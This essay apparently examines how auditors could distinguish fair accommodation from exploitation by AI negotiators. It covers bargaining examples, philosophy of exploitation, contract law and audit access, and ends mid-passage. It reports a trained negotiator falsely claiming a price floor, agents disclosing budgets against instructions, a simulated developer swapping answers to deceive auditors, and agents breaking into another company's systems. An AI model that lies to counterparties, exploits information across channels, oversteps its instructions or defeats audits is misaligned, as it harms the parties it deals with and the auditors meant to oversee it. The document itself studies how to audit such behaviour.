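# Telling fair accommodation from exploitation when an AI negotiates separately with several parties: the tests an auditor could use

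## The setting: one AI negotiator, several parties, and an auditor

An AI negotiator is a software system that makes and answers offers on someone's behalf. Large companies already use such systems to agree terms with suppliers, and one system can carry on many conversations at once. Each conversation usually runs over a separate channel, so a supplier sees only its own conversation with the negotiator. The negotiator can therefore tailor its price and arguments to the information it has about each supplier, and two suppliers of the same thing can get quite different deals.

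This is often a good thing. A small firm short of cash may care more about early payment than about price, and a negotiator that notices this can offer early payment at a slightly lower price, which suits everyone. But the same skill works just as well on a firm that doesn't know what its goods would sell for elsewhere, or on a dozen firms that would all have refused if they could have compared offers. The firms can't easily tell whether they were accommodated or exploited, because none of them sees the other deals. An auditor with some right to inspect what the negotiator did, such as a regulator, an outside specialist or the company's own compliance staff, might do better. It is much less clear what an auditor could test for, and whether the tests would work against a negotiator cleverer than the auditor.

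From here on, "client" means the person or body the negotiator acts for, and "party" means any person, firm or state on the other side. "Tailoring" means fitting the terms or the message to what the negotiator knows about one party. It counts as accommodation when it responds to the party's real needs, costs or alternatives, and as exploitation when it takes advantage of the party's false beliefs, impaired judgement or isolation from the others. These definitions are less precise than they sound, as a small example shows.

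### Three sellers

A client wants three goods, one from each of three sellers. Each good is worth 100 to the client, which can't get it elsewhere, and costs its seller 50 to supply. Seller A knows that another buyer would pay it 80. Seller B has no other buyer. Seller C also has another buyer who would pay 80, which the client's AI negotiator knows but C does not. The negotiator pays A 90, B 75 and C 75.

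In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is the best it can get without a deal with the negotiator, which for A is a sale at 80. Its reservation price is the worst price it would accept, which for a seller is the lowest. The surplus is the two sides' total gain from a deal, compared with having no deal. Buying from A creates a surplus of 20, because A could have sold for 80 anyway, while buying from B creates a surplus of 50, because B would otherwise have sold nothing.

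| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Other buyer's offer | 80, known to A | none | 80, unknown to C |
| Reservation price | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Price paid | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Surplus | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Seller's gain over its outside option | 10 | 25 | −5 |
| Client's gain | 10 | 25 | 25 |

A and B get different prices for a reason many people would accept. A could make a deal elsewhere and B could not, and in both deals the two sides split the surplus equally, which is one of several divisions that bargaining theorists defend.

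A's and B's reservation prices match their outside options, but C's does not, because C doesn't know what its outside option is worth. C believes it is in B's position and would accept anything above 50, while its real alternative is worth 80. It signs, and ends up 5 worse off than if it had refused and found the other buyer. The deal creates only 20, but the client gains 25, and the extra 5 is C's loss. If C had known what the negotiator knew, the same even split would have given it 90.

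Yet B and C got the same price, possibly after the same conversation. An auditor looking for unequal treatment would flag A, who has nothing to complain about, and miss C.

Someone could object to C's deal on procedural or substantive grounds. Procedural fairness depends on how the parties reached a deal, including what each side knew, whether anyone lied, and whether each was free to refuse. Substantive fairness depends only on the terms. A deal can have one without the other. If the negotiator had been honest with B and paid it 51, the procedure would be fair, but B would get only 1 of the 50 units of gain. If it had lied to A about the client's budget and still paid 90, the terms would look fair. The negotiator may have told C nothing false and only kept quiet, and theories of exploitation disagree about whether that is wrong.

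### What the auditor may see

The least an auditor can get is the final terms: 90, 75, 75. Nothing in those three numbers points to C.

Transcripts add what each side wrote. If C wrote that it had nobody else to sell to, the auditor learns what C believed, but not that C was mistaken. To learn that, the auditor needs the negotiator's data, meaning the files, market feeds and notes from other channels that the negotiator could draw on. The other buyer at 80 would appear there.

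An auditor with access to the model itself can also re-run the negotiation under changed conditions. A re-run in which C knows about its other buyer would be more informative than one in which the record of that buyer is deleted. With the record deleted, the price may well stay at 75, because a negotiator that knew nothing of the buyer would treat C just as it treats B.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor choose inputs and study the outputs, grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives a full view, including the weights and the intermediate values the model computes. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as documentation, training data and deployment details. Re-runs need at least black-box access, and the negotiator's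 files come closest to the outside-the-box kind.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because it lets an auditor query an AI system repeatedly, and describes the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee holds only if the answers come from the system in use and the system behaves the same way under test. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what the auditors could see. In one experiment, a simulated developer dishonestly answered each query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no output did no better than chance at detecting the swap, however many queries they made. Detection improved as auditors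 saw more of the model's internals.

The most useful resources varied by task. To estimate the gap between a model's average outputs for two groups, the simulated auditors needed many queries and gained little from seeing the model's internals, which makes sense because the averages depend only on the outputs. For detecting lies told by large language models, 100 transcripts with access to a single inner layer gave slightly better results than 3,000 without it. But the detectors had trained on one type of lie, and on other types their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The experiments on group gaps and on swapped answers used toy classifiers with five inputs, which are much simpler than an AI negotiator that writes prose, so the general pattern is more likely to carry over than the numbers.

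Outside auditors rarely get to choose how much access they have. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a company's internal teams may see everything while external researchers often work from inputs and outputs alone, so the most independent people tend to see the least. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) asks for access deep enough to give outsiders assurance and secure enough to satisfy the company. That is a fair aim, but recent practice falls well short of it. In one case, autonomous agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days in OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

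### Negotiators in use today

AI negotiators do most of their visible work in procurement. A retailer like Walmart has thousands of small suppliers whose contracts are worth too little to occupy a human buyer, so these suppliers traditionally got take-it-or-leave-it standard terms. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, whose data run to 2023, reports that a chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once and that Walmart's saved the company 7% to 10% on average. In return, suppliers got better termination conditions, earlier payment or a chance of more business, and 83% of those surveyed liked being able to counteroffer. Staff decide beforehand which trade-offs the chatbot may make. This looks like accommodation and may well be, but the buyer's savings don't show what any supplier could have got elsewhere.

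Companies have since begun to drop human sign-off. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes Walmart settling replenishment terms for cheap, frequently bought goods with no human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a person still approved the final agreement. The system there got better prices from a supplier the more rounds it had bargained with that supplier.

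*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied negotiations in which AI agents represented both buyer and seller. Nine language models bargained over real products, from electronics to houses, with every model playing buyer and seller against every other. The seller's agent was given the list price and the wholesale cost. The buyer's agent was given the list price and a budget, set at one of five levels from 20% above list price to 20% below wholesale cost. Cost and budget served as reservation prices. Each pairing negotiated over 50 products, once at each budget level, with at most 30 rounds per negotiation.

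To measure the effect of unequal strength, Zhu and colleagues first had DeepSeek-R1, one of their stronger models, bargain with itself, then replaced it on one side with a weaker model. They compared only the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weaker buyers paid roughly 2% more, while weaker sellers received 9.5% less on average. GPT-3.5 did worst as a seller, receiving 14.13% less. The paper calls this lost profit, but the percentages match changes in the average price paid. The seller's costs were the same either way, so profit must have fallen by a larger percentage.

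Some individual failures are more relevant to exploitation than the averages are. Buyers' agents sometimes revealed their budget when the seller asked, against their instructions, and sellers' agents then set their offers at that figure even when it was above the list price. Discounts also shrank as budgets grew, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets, so richer users paid more for the same product. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to buyers' agents that stopped bargaining once a price fell within budget, which could happen without any seller planning it.

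In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), people who got worse deals because their AI agent was weaker apparently didn't notice. The company, which makes the Claude models, had agents buy and sell the real belongings of 69 employees, resulting in 186 deals. In parallel runs, it secretly gave some of the employees a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, people with the stronger model rated their deals 4.05 on average, and people with the weaker one rated theirs 4.06. This was a small pilot among volunteers from one office, but an auditor who relied on complaints would have missed the difference in prices.

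Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between nine models from three companies. The more capable models created more surplus, and the weakest accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% or less for the rest. But who got the surplus depended more on which company had made the model than on how capable it was. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer took 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. The most capable Qwen model was also the worst seller against other companies' models. A lopsided division may therefore come from a model's habits rather than from any use of what it knows about the other side.

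### How far off a superhuman negotiator is

An AI negotiator far better than any human is hypothetical. In all of these experiments, models bargained with models, and none compared a model with expert human negotiators.

There is even evidence that ordinary models fail to benefit from what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents bargain over ten terms of a car sale, and in some trials gave one agent a ranked list of the other's priorities. The agents' reasoning showed that they read the list correctly, but they then mostly gave the other side what it wanted. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better than it otherwise would have, and the seller did worse. The models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

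Training can quickly make a model better at this kind of bargaining, at least on a narrow task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, tested a setting close to this one. One seller negotiated with three buyers in sealed channels, without knowing their budgets, and could close only one deal. It had too few messages to finish every conversation. They trained a fairly small open model as the seller, rewarding profit and penalizing sales below cost and breaches of the format rules. On the deals it closed, the trained seller captured 70% of the gap between its cost and the list price, and 99.5% of those deals were with the buyer who had the largest budget. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, a much more general system, captured 18% of the gap and reached the buyer with the largest budget in 38% of its deals. With five buyers and less predictable budgets,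 the trained seller still did better, but by a smaller margin.

The AI negotiator quoted the list price to each buyer in turn, then sent its remaining messages to those who raised their bids. Its reward did not depend on truthfulness. In one transcript, it told a buyer that it could not go below $34.99 for a stroller caddy that had cost it $18.75, and three turns later it sold the caddy to another buyer for $32.50.

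A superhuman negotiator would presumably take this further in two ways. It would infer more from a few messages, which might reveal a party's reservation price, how badly it needs the deal and what it has failed to find out. It would also plan all its conversations together. Simple versions of such planning exist. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) derives a rule for how many dialogues a procurement agent should open at once, with one price ceiling for all of them.

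A far more capable system could carry facts from one channel to another thousands of times a day. Suppose A, arguing for a better price, mentions that it has another buyer at 80. The negotiator works out that this buyer would also take C's goods, but doesn't tell C. An auditor who reads C's transcript will find a polite exchange and a price that C was glad to accept, because the information about the other buyer is in A's transcript.

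## Unfair process and unfair terms: what makes a bargain exploitative

Nobody lied to C, and C was glad to sell. To call C's deal exploitative, an auditor needs an account of exploitation that explains why it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), most philosophers agree that exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, and that the exploiter must gain by it. They disagree about whether the unfairness lies in the terms or in how the parties reached them.

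Exploitation doesn't have to leave the victim worse off. A hiker lost in the desert who pays a stranger $1,000 for water still gains, because the water saves the hiker's life. Philosophers write mostly about cases like this, because the harmful ones usually involve fraud or force, and it's easy to explain what is wrong with those. The useful test cases here are B's deal at 75, C's deal at 75, and the harsher version of B's deal, in which the negotiator is honest but pays only 51.

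### The price in a fair market

An old answer is that the fair price is the market price. John Locke thought that a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in Dunkirk, where there was nearly a famine, than in Ostend, provided the buyers could afford it. But if anchors normally sold for £100, it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one. That price would reflect the captain's predicament rather than the kind of supply and demand that raised the price of corn in Dunkirk.

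Locke's rule is awkward for a negotiator that sets a separate price for each party. If such negotiators handled most deals in a market, the rule would also be hard to apply, because there would be no going rate to compare with.

Alan Wertheimer's book *Exploitation* (1996) instead defines the fair price as what the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market with no gaps in information and no undue pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a procedural account because the conditions that produce the price make it fair, but an auditor would use it to check terms.

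The test works well for C. With full information, the client and the other buyer would bid against each other, and C would get at least 80. It works badly for B because B has no other buyer. The auditor has to invent a market, and the result depends on who is in it. If many buyers valued B's goods at 100 and competed for them, the price would approach 100. If many sellers could supply the same goods at a cost of 50, the price would approach 50. Both 75 and 51 fall within that range.

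Wertheimer's conditions may also be too strict. Information is often costly to get, and people sell it all the time, as universities do. Someone who has forgotten their lunch will pay more for a sandwich than usual, and nobody thinks the seller has wronged them. The size and source of the information gap or the pressure seem to matter. A client that had paid for a market study would have a better claim to profit from C's ignorance than one that had intercepted the other buyer's letter.

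### Excessive gain and the power to refuse

Other philosophers start from one side's weakness. In Allen Wood's theory, exploitation is the use of someone's vulnerability, whatever the size of the gain. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) object with the example of a desert café that sells water to thirsty hikers for about what customers pay elsewhere. The hikers would pay far more, but the café takes only a modest gain, so it seems wrong to call this exploitation.

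Mikhail Valdman's *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009) defines wrongful exploitation as taking an excessive gain from someone who has no reasonable way to refuse. At a price of 75, B has no complaint, because the client gains no more than B does. At 51, the client takes 49 of the 50 units, and whether that is exploitation depends on how badly B needs the sale. B could turn the offer down if it had plenty of other business, but not if it were about to miss its payroll.

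In C's case, the client gains 25 from a deal that creates only 20, which is excessive on almost any view. Yet C could have refused, since another buyer was available, so C doesn't meet Valdman's condition if it concerns the options C really had. C does meet it if only the options C knew about count, because refusing 75 would have looked foolish. The second reading fits the purpose of the condition better, since an option C doesn't know about gives C no protection. On that reading, the auditor has to find out what C believed as well as what the market offered.

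### Domination

Nicholas Vrousalis denies that exploitation requires unfairness. *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination* (Vrousalis 2013) defines exploitation as using another's vulnerability to extract a net benefit, within a systematic relationship. He is most interested in vulnerability to someone else's power. He imagines people stuck at different depths in a pit, with occasional mudslides. The mudslides alone don't put anyone in another's power, but if someone higher up has a rope and can choose whether to throw it, the person below is vulnerable to that choice. Vrousalis argues that in economic life, this kind of power comes from owning much more than the other side.

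A small supplier that deals regularly with a giant retailer could therefore have a complaint at 75 as well as at 51. An auditor applying this account would learn more from the two firms' balance sheets than from the price.

Vrousalis also counts plain ignorance as a vulnerability, but a non-economic one. He thinks it is usually impossible to stop people from taking advantage of it. He sets it aside and builds his fuller theory on economic power, so only his general definition can cover C, and only if the dealings are systematic.

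On Vrousalis's account, exploitation can be unintentional, which makes the account particularly suitable for an AI negotiator. In his example, a poor man has to sell his expensive coat to buy food. The buyer mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire and offers very little, and the man accepts because he is desperate. Vrousalis holds that the buyer has exploited him without knowing it. By contrast, Benjamin Ferguson's earlier account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, says that exploiters must gain unfairly and must also believe, or be negligent in failing to believe, that their gain wrongs the other person. An auditor could show from the files that the negotiator had a record of C's other buyer, but it would be much harder to show that the negotiator, or anyone at the client, thought using that record was wrong.

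Richard Arneson objects to the domination account because using someone's weakness looks harmless when the terms are fair. A sandwich seller, for example, profits from hunger every day. Vrousalis (2016) replies that Arneson's own fairness-based account misses real cases of exploitation and reduces exploitation to unfairness. The sandwich seller still seems to be a problem for Vrousalis, because most trade depends on one side having something the other lacks.

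### Valid consent

Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, locates the wrong of exploitation in the bargaining process. He accepts that unfair terms are wrong, other things being equal, but argues that valid consent removes the wrong. People can validly agree to buy cigarettes or lottery tickets, which tend to leave them worse off, and they can validly work for nothing. If someone can sell a thing at a fair price and can also give it away, it's hard to see why they can't sell it at an unfair price in between. Ferguson considered selling a neighbour an old smartwatch for $20 when it would have fetched $75, and eventually gave it to her, but he was entitled to do either or to charge the full $75.

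One reply is that selling cheaply as a favour differs from selling cheaply because one can't get more. Ferguson agrees, since only the second seller would have taken a higher price if offered. But the buyer may be unable to tell which kind of seller they are dealing with, and whether the buyer did wrong would then depend on something only the seller knows.

For Ferguson, a deal is wrongful only if consent was undermined by fraud, by pressure that disrupts a person's judgement, or by coercion, which he defines as a threat to do something one has no right to do. B's deal at 51 does not meet this test, because B knew the facts and had time to think, and the client had a right to walk away.

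C faced no fraud, pressure or threat either. However, one of Ferguson's examples of invalid consent is a patient who agrees to a medical procedure without proper information about the alternatives, and C also lacked information about its alternatives. Unlike a doctor, a buyer ordinarily has no duty to give the other party that information, so the verdict on C depends on what the negotiator owed it.

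| Account | B at 75 | B at 51 | C at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer: below the informed competitive price | Unclear | Unclear | Exploitative |
| Valdman: excessive gain, no reasonable way to refuse | Not exploitative | Exploitative if B badly needs the sale | Exploitative if only the options C knew about count |
| Vrousalis: gain from another's vulnerability | Exploitative if the client has economic power over B | The same as at 75 | Exploitative on the general definition, if the dealings are systematic |
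| Ferguson: invalid consent | Not wrongful | Not wrongful | Wrongful if the negotiator owed C the information |

If an audit standard simply prohibited exploitation, the auditor would have to choose among these columns of verdicts. Only Wertheimer's account settles C's case without further facts about C or the relationship, and it can do so only because a rival buyer supplies a price.

### How a helpful deal could be worse than none

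The client had no duty to buy from B. If it had walked away, B would have gained nothing, and nobody would have accused the client of exploitation. Buying at 51 left B better off by 1, so it is puzzling how the deal could be wrong when it would have been permissible not to help B at all.

This puzzle rests on what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. In Wertheimer's standard statement, a deal cannot be morally worse than no deal if the stronger side has a right not to deal, both sides gain and consent, and nobody else suffers. The claim threatens most theories of exploitation because, as Berkey (2016) observes in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation?*, they are mainly attempts to explain what is wrong with deals that people enter voluntarily.

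Matt Zwolinski uses the non-worseness claim to defend price gouging, which means sharply raising the price of necessities after an emergency. Someone who takes generators to a disaster area and sells them at inflated prices does more for the victims than someone who stays at home, yet people blame only the seller. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) argues that the practice is morally permissible, that laws against it are unjustified, and that it need not reflect badly on the seller's character. Zwolinski (2009) later grants that the claim supports only the view that gouging is permissible, not that gougers are virtuous.

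Most exploitation theorists reject the claim, though they disagree about where it goes wrong. A common reply is that nobody has to deal, but anyone who does must deal fairly. Ferguson points out a problem with basing this conditional duty on B's interests. B prefers a fair deal to an unfair one, but also prefers an unfair deal to none. If B's interests are strong enough to give it a right to fair terms, they should also give it a right to some deal, and few people think buyers have a general duty to buy.

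One could also accept that gouging is no worse than staying at home, but conclude that staying at home is worse than people think. This argument has some force in a disaster but very little in ordinary procurement.

Faraci (2019) argues in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* that a deal can be wrongful even though outsiders should not prevent it, because preventing it would take away a benefit. Auditors may find this position more useful, since it would let them report the deal at 51 as exploitative without asking anyone to cancel it.

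Wertheimer's argument about strategy avoids these difficulties because it is about how a rule would change the next offer. If a monopolist can't charge an extortionate price, it may charge a reasonable one instead of leaving. The client can't get B's goods elsewhere and would still gain 25 at a price of 75, so a rule against paying B 51 would probably get B a better price rather than prevent the sale. The argument fails in a highly competitive market, because the buyer has no spare gain to give up.

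The non-worseness claim fits C less well, since it's unclear that C gained. C made 25 over its costs by selling to the client at 75. Without that offer, it would have made 30 if it had found the other buyer and nothing if it had not. The deal therefore raised C's expected profit only if its chance of finding that buyer was below five in six. This makes for an uncomfortable defence, because the less C knew, the more the negotiator can claim to have helped. The defence works only if the deal should be compared with no deal, rather than with telling C about the other buyer or paying C as if it knew.

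The condition that nobody else suffers is also a problem when an AI negotiates with several parties separately, because a deal with one party can weaken the others' positions.

### Unconscionability in contract law

Courts also distinguish unfair process from unfair terms when someone asks them not to enforce a contract because it is unconscionable, which roughly means too unfair to uphold. In a 1967 article, *Unconscionability and the Code*, the American law professor Arthur Leff called the first procedural unconscionability and the second substantive unconscionability. A typical procedural fault is a term buried in small print. Many American courts require some of each. Some, notably in California, use a sliding scale, so the harsher the terms, the less procedural unfairness a party has to prove, and vice versa.

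A sliding scale suits an auditor who has partial evidence of both unfair process and unfair terms, but it would still miss some cases. B at 51 could point to very lopsided terms, but if the negotiator was honest and hid no clauses, B would have little evidence of an unfair process. C's loss of 5 is fairly mild, so C would need strong evidence about the process, and silence alone might not be enough.

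The leading Canadian case is the Supreme Court's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). Uber's standard contract required drivers to arbitrate disputes in the Netherlands and, according to Lerners' *Heller v. Uber in the SCC, Part 3*, to pay US$14,500 up front. When David Heller, a driver, sued in Ontario, Uber tried to enforce the arbitration clause. Seven of the nine judges found it unconscionable. Justice Brown agreed that it was invalid, but his reason was that it denied Heller access to justice. Justice Côté dissented and would have respected the agreement to arbitrate.

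The majority in *Heller* used a two-part test that requires inequality of bargaining power and an improvident bargain. *Unconscionable* (2020), a law firm's note on the case, explains that inequality exists when one party can't protect its interests in the bargaining, which may be due to differences in knowledge or experience, or to a personal vulnerability. It can also exist when only one side understands the full impact of the terms. A bargain is improvident if it unduly advantages the stronger party or unduly disadvantages the weaker one. The unfairness need not be gross, and the court judges it in context and as of the time the parties made the contract (Girgis, 2020). The contract in *Heller* met both parts of the test because Uber had greater power, the contract gave no information about the cost of arbitration, and that cost was out of proportion to what a driver might claim.

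C could argue that its lack of knowledge left it unable to protect its interests. But C understood its contract, and a court might treat its ignorance of the market as an ordinary business risk. The rule about timing would help C, because the other buyer already existed when C signed. It wouldn't help if that buyer had turned up a week later, since C would then only have been unlucky.

The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), presents the decision as aimed at standard form contracts, which one side writes and the other can only accept. An AI negotiator can instead negotiate an individual contract with every supplier. Courts used to worrying about standard forms shouldn't find this very reassuring, since the negotiator may know far more about each supplier than the drafter of a standard form did.

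### What the negotiator's role permits

In procurement, the negotiator is usually C's opponent, acting for the client at arm's length, with each side looking after its own interests. People in this position can normally keep what they know about the market to themselves. The negotiator may therefore bargain hard and say nothing about C's other buyer, but it may not tell C that no such buyer exists. Volunteering the information would cost the client about 15, because an informed C would get 90 from an even split instead of 75. A human purchasing agent who volunteered it would be letting the employer down, so a duty to tell C would have to come from the law or the client's instructions.

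A stricter rule could let the negotiator keep quiet but forbid it to pay C less than the 80 it knows C could get elsewhere. C's ignorance could then affect how the two sides divide the 20 units the deal creates, but it could not leave C worse off than its real alternative. The usual argument for letting buyers profit from private knowledge is that they would otherwise have no reason to look for it. That argument is much weaker when the negotiator learned the fact without effort in its conversation with A.

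A neutral mediator acts for neither side. Suppose the buyer and C both ask an AI system to help them agree on terms, and the system knows about the other buyer from a confidential session with A. It must not use this knowledge against C, so it can't recommend 75 as a fair price. If it promised A confidentiality, it may not be able to tell C about the other buyer either. It could suggest that C check the market before signing, propose a price of at least 80 without explaining why, or withdraw. Each of these reveals something, and C may well guess the reason. The hardest case is when C itself proposes 75. A mediator that only carries messages could pass the offer on, but one that has agreed to advise on fairness could not endorse it.

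If the negotiator represents all the parties, C is as much its client as the buyer is. It must then correct C's ignorance, as C's own lawyer would, and may not use it at all. But each extra unit for C comes out of the buyer's share, so the negotiator can't do its best for both. Human lawyers generally may not act for both sides of a contested deal without their informed consent, for much the same reason. The sellers' interests may also conflict. If the other buyer wants only one lot, telling C about that buyer could deprive A of the alternative that got A its 90. A common representative needs a rule, accepted by everyone in advance, for sharing information and dividing the gains.

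Before judging the deal, an auditor should establish the negotiator's role, considering both the role described in the client's paperwork and the one C had reason to believe it had. If a buyer's chatbot offers to help a supplier find the best arrangement for its business, the supplier may treat it as an adviser. If C stopped looking for other buyers for that reason, the negotiator could no longer justify its silence on the grounds that it was an ordinary opponent.

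## Testing the outcome: each party's share of the gain

Once an auditor knows the negotiator's role, the contract terms are the easiest thing to examine. To test them, the auditor estimates each party's outside option, works out how much surplus the deal created, decides what share of it would have been fair, and compares the resulting price with the one in the contract. The auditor doesn't need to understand how the negotiator reasons, which is an advantage when the negotiator is cleverer than the auditor. The test depends only on the values of the two sides and their actual alternatives, so it doesn't require an imaginary market, unlike Wertheimer's benchmark for B.

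### Dividing the surplus

The standard way to calculate a share comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 set out four conditions for a reasonable bargain. No other deal should be better for both sides. Two sides in identical positions should get the same. The result should not depend on the units used to measure each side's gain, and removing options that the two sides would not have chosen should not change it. The only solution that meets all four conditions is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, with each side's gain measured from what it would have without an agreement.

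For a simple sale, let v be what the goods are worth to the client, o the seller's outside option and p the price. If both sides care only about money and don't mind risk, the client gains v − p and the seller gains p − o. The product (v − p)(p − o) is largest at

p = (v + o) / 2,

which is halfway between the client's value and the seller's outside option. For A, that is halfway between 100 and 80, or 90. Both sides gain 10, and the product is 100. At a price of 85, the gains would be 15 and 5, and the product only 75. For B, whose outside option is to save its cost of 50, the formula gives 75.

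The split is even because Nash assumed that the sides bargain equally well. Economists often drop this assumption and give each side a weight for its bargaining power. If the seller's weight is w, the price becomes o + w(v − o), and any price for B between 50 and 100 matches some value of w. A price of 51 matches a weight of 2%, and the 70% share that Qwen buyers took in Liang and Xu's trials would mean a price of 65. An auditor who accepts such weights can't object to any price that leaves both sides with a gain, since the client can always answer that the seller bargained badly. Insisting on equal weights lets the auditor object, but it is a judgement about fairness rather than a description of how people bargain.

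### When an outside option should matter

Many economists think the midpoint formula gives outside options too much influence. If a seller has a cost of 50 and another buyer who would pay 60, the midpoint between 60 and 100 is 80. The seller gets 5 more than the 75 B gets because it has another buyer. But a seller that could get 75 by staying would be foolish to leave for 60, and the client knows this. Since the threat to leave isn't credible, it's hard to see why the client should pay more because of it.

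Under the alternative rule, the two sides first set a price halfway between the seller's cost and the client's value, ignoring the seller's outside option. In all three of our deals, that price is 75. An outside option below 75 changes nothing. If it is above 75, the client has to match it to keep the seller, but need not pay more. With c for the seller's cost, the price is the larger of (v + c) / 2 and o.

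Under the outside-option rule, A gets 80, because A's outside option of 80 is better than the ordinary split. The midpoint rule gave A 90. The difference of 10 is half the surplus in A's deal, and none of it comes from measurement error, because both calculations use the same exact figures. If the negotiator had paid A 80, an auditor using the midpoint rule would report that the client had taken the whole surplus, but an auditor using the outside-option rule would find nothing wrong.

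Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two rules on people who bargained with an outside option available. Under the midpoint rule, each one-unit increase in the value of the seller's outside option raises the price by half a unit. Under the outside-option rule, the price stays flat until the outside option exceeds the ordinary split, then rises one for one with it. The midpoint rule was the conventional predictor at the time, and Binmore and his colleagues thought economists had been using it naively. Their own analysis of strategic bargaining implied that an outside option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would otherwise leave, and this prediction performed well against the conventional one.

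A later experiment also favours a version of the outside-option rule, though for a different kind of deal. *Honesty and Informal Agreements* (Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016) studied agreements that nobody could enforce, where each person might profit by breaking their word. It compared four models. Two split the gains over what each person would get without an agreement, and two split the total evenly and ignored those fallback payoffs. The model that clearly performed best split the total evenly, provided that both people still gained after allowing for the effort of resisting temptation. Where an even split would leave someone worse off than no deal, as 75 would leave A, this model permits any efficient deal from which both sides gain. For A, that means any price between 80 and 100, so an auditor could not use even the best model to determine whether 90 was right.

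Both experiments were about what people do, so if the terms match the outside-option rule, the auditor can say that ordinary bargaining might well have produced them, but not that they are fair. The choice of rule also depends on why talks would end. The argument about empty threats assumes that a seller leaves only when it chooses to. If talks could collapse by accident, say because the client's budget is frozen, each side's fallback affects the terms even when neither would choose to leave, and the midpoint rule is more plausible. Real procurement talks probably end sometimes by choice and sometimes by accident.

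### What the test catches

C's deal fails on either rule, as long as the auditor uses C's real outside option.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Midpoint rule, real outside options | 90 | 75 | 90 |
| Outside-option rule, real outside options | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Midpoint rule, what each party believed | 90 | 75 | 75 |

C lost 15 by the midpoint rule and 5 by the outside-option rule. But no sensible rule would give C less than 80, because C could have had 80 by refusing. An auditor therefore doesn't need to choose a theory of fair division to check that each party's price is at least as good as its real outside option, which makes this check the firmest part of the outcome test.

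The floor does not protect B from a price of 51, which would still be 1 above its outside option. To object to that price, the auditor needs a view on how to divide the surplus. Both rules give 75 to a seller with no other buyer, so B would be 24 short. The rules give different results only for parties that have some alternative to the deal, and these are usually not the parties an auditor worries about most.

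The test can easily go wrong, as the last row of the table shows. Because C believed it was in B's position, the fair prices calculated from the parties' beliefs are 90, 75 and 75. The negotiator paid exactly these prices, so it passes with a perfect score.

An auditor could make this mistake without noticing, because the negotiator's file might correctly give C's reservation price as 50. In laboratory studies, the reservation price and the outside option are usually the same number, which the experimenter assigns to the player. In C's case they differ by 30, and the complaint is entirely about that difference. To measure it, the auditor has to find out what somebody else would have paid on the day C signed.

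Even a real offer from another buyer must be valued carefully. Suppose that selling to the other buyer would have cost C an extra 6 for delivery. C's outside option is then worth 74, and its price of 75 is above the floor. Under the outside-option rule, C got exactly what it should have, because 74 is less than the ordinary split. Under the midpoint rule, C should have got 87 and is 12 short. An error of 6 in one estimate, which is quite likely, could therefore turn a clear finding against the client into a dispute over which rule to apply.

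The auditor also has to put a money value on everything in the contract besides the price. Say B is short of cash, early payment is worth 6 to it, and paying early costs the client 2. The negotiator offers 72 with early payment. An auditor who looked only at the price would conclude that B got 3 less than an even split. But early payment raises the surplus from 50 to 54. B gains 72 + 6 − 50, or 28, and the client gains 26, so B does slightly better than an even split. This is a clear case of accommodation, but the auditor can recognize it only by knowing what early payment was worth to B.

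### Why the figures are hard to get

In practice, the seller knows its own costs and the buyer knows what the goods are worth to it. Each has a reason to mislead the other, because the seller gets a better price by exaggerating its costs and the buyer gets one by understating what the goods are worth to it.

*Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) describes a seller whose cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. Each knows only its own figure. They submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Even if both would like to be honest, each can make more money by shading its offer. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The seller asks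 for two-thirds of its cost plus 50. The buyer, if its value is between 50 and 150, offers two-thirds of its value plus about 16.7.

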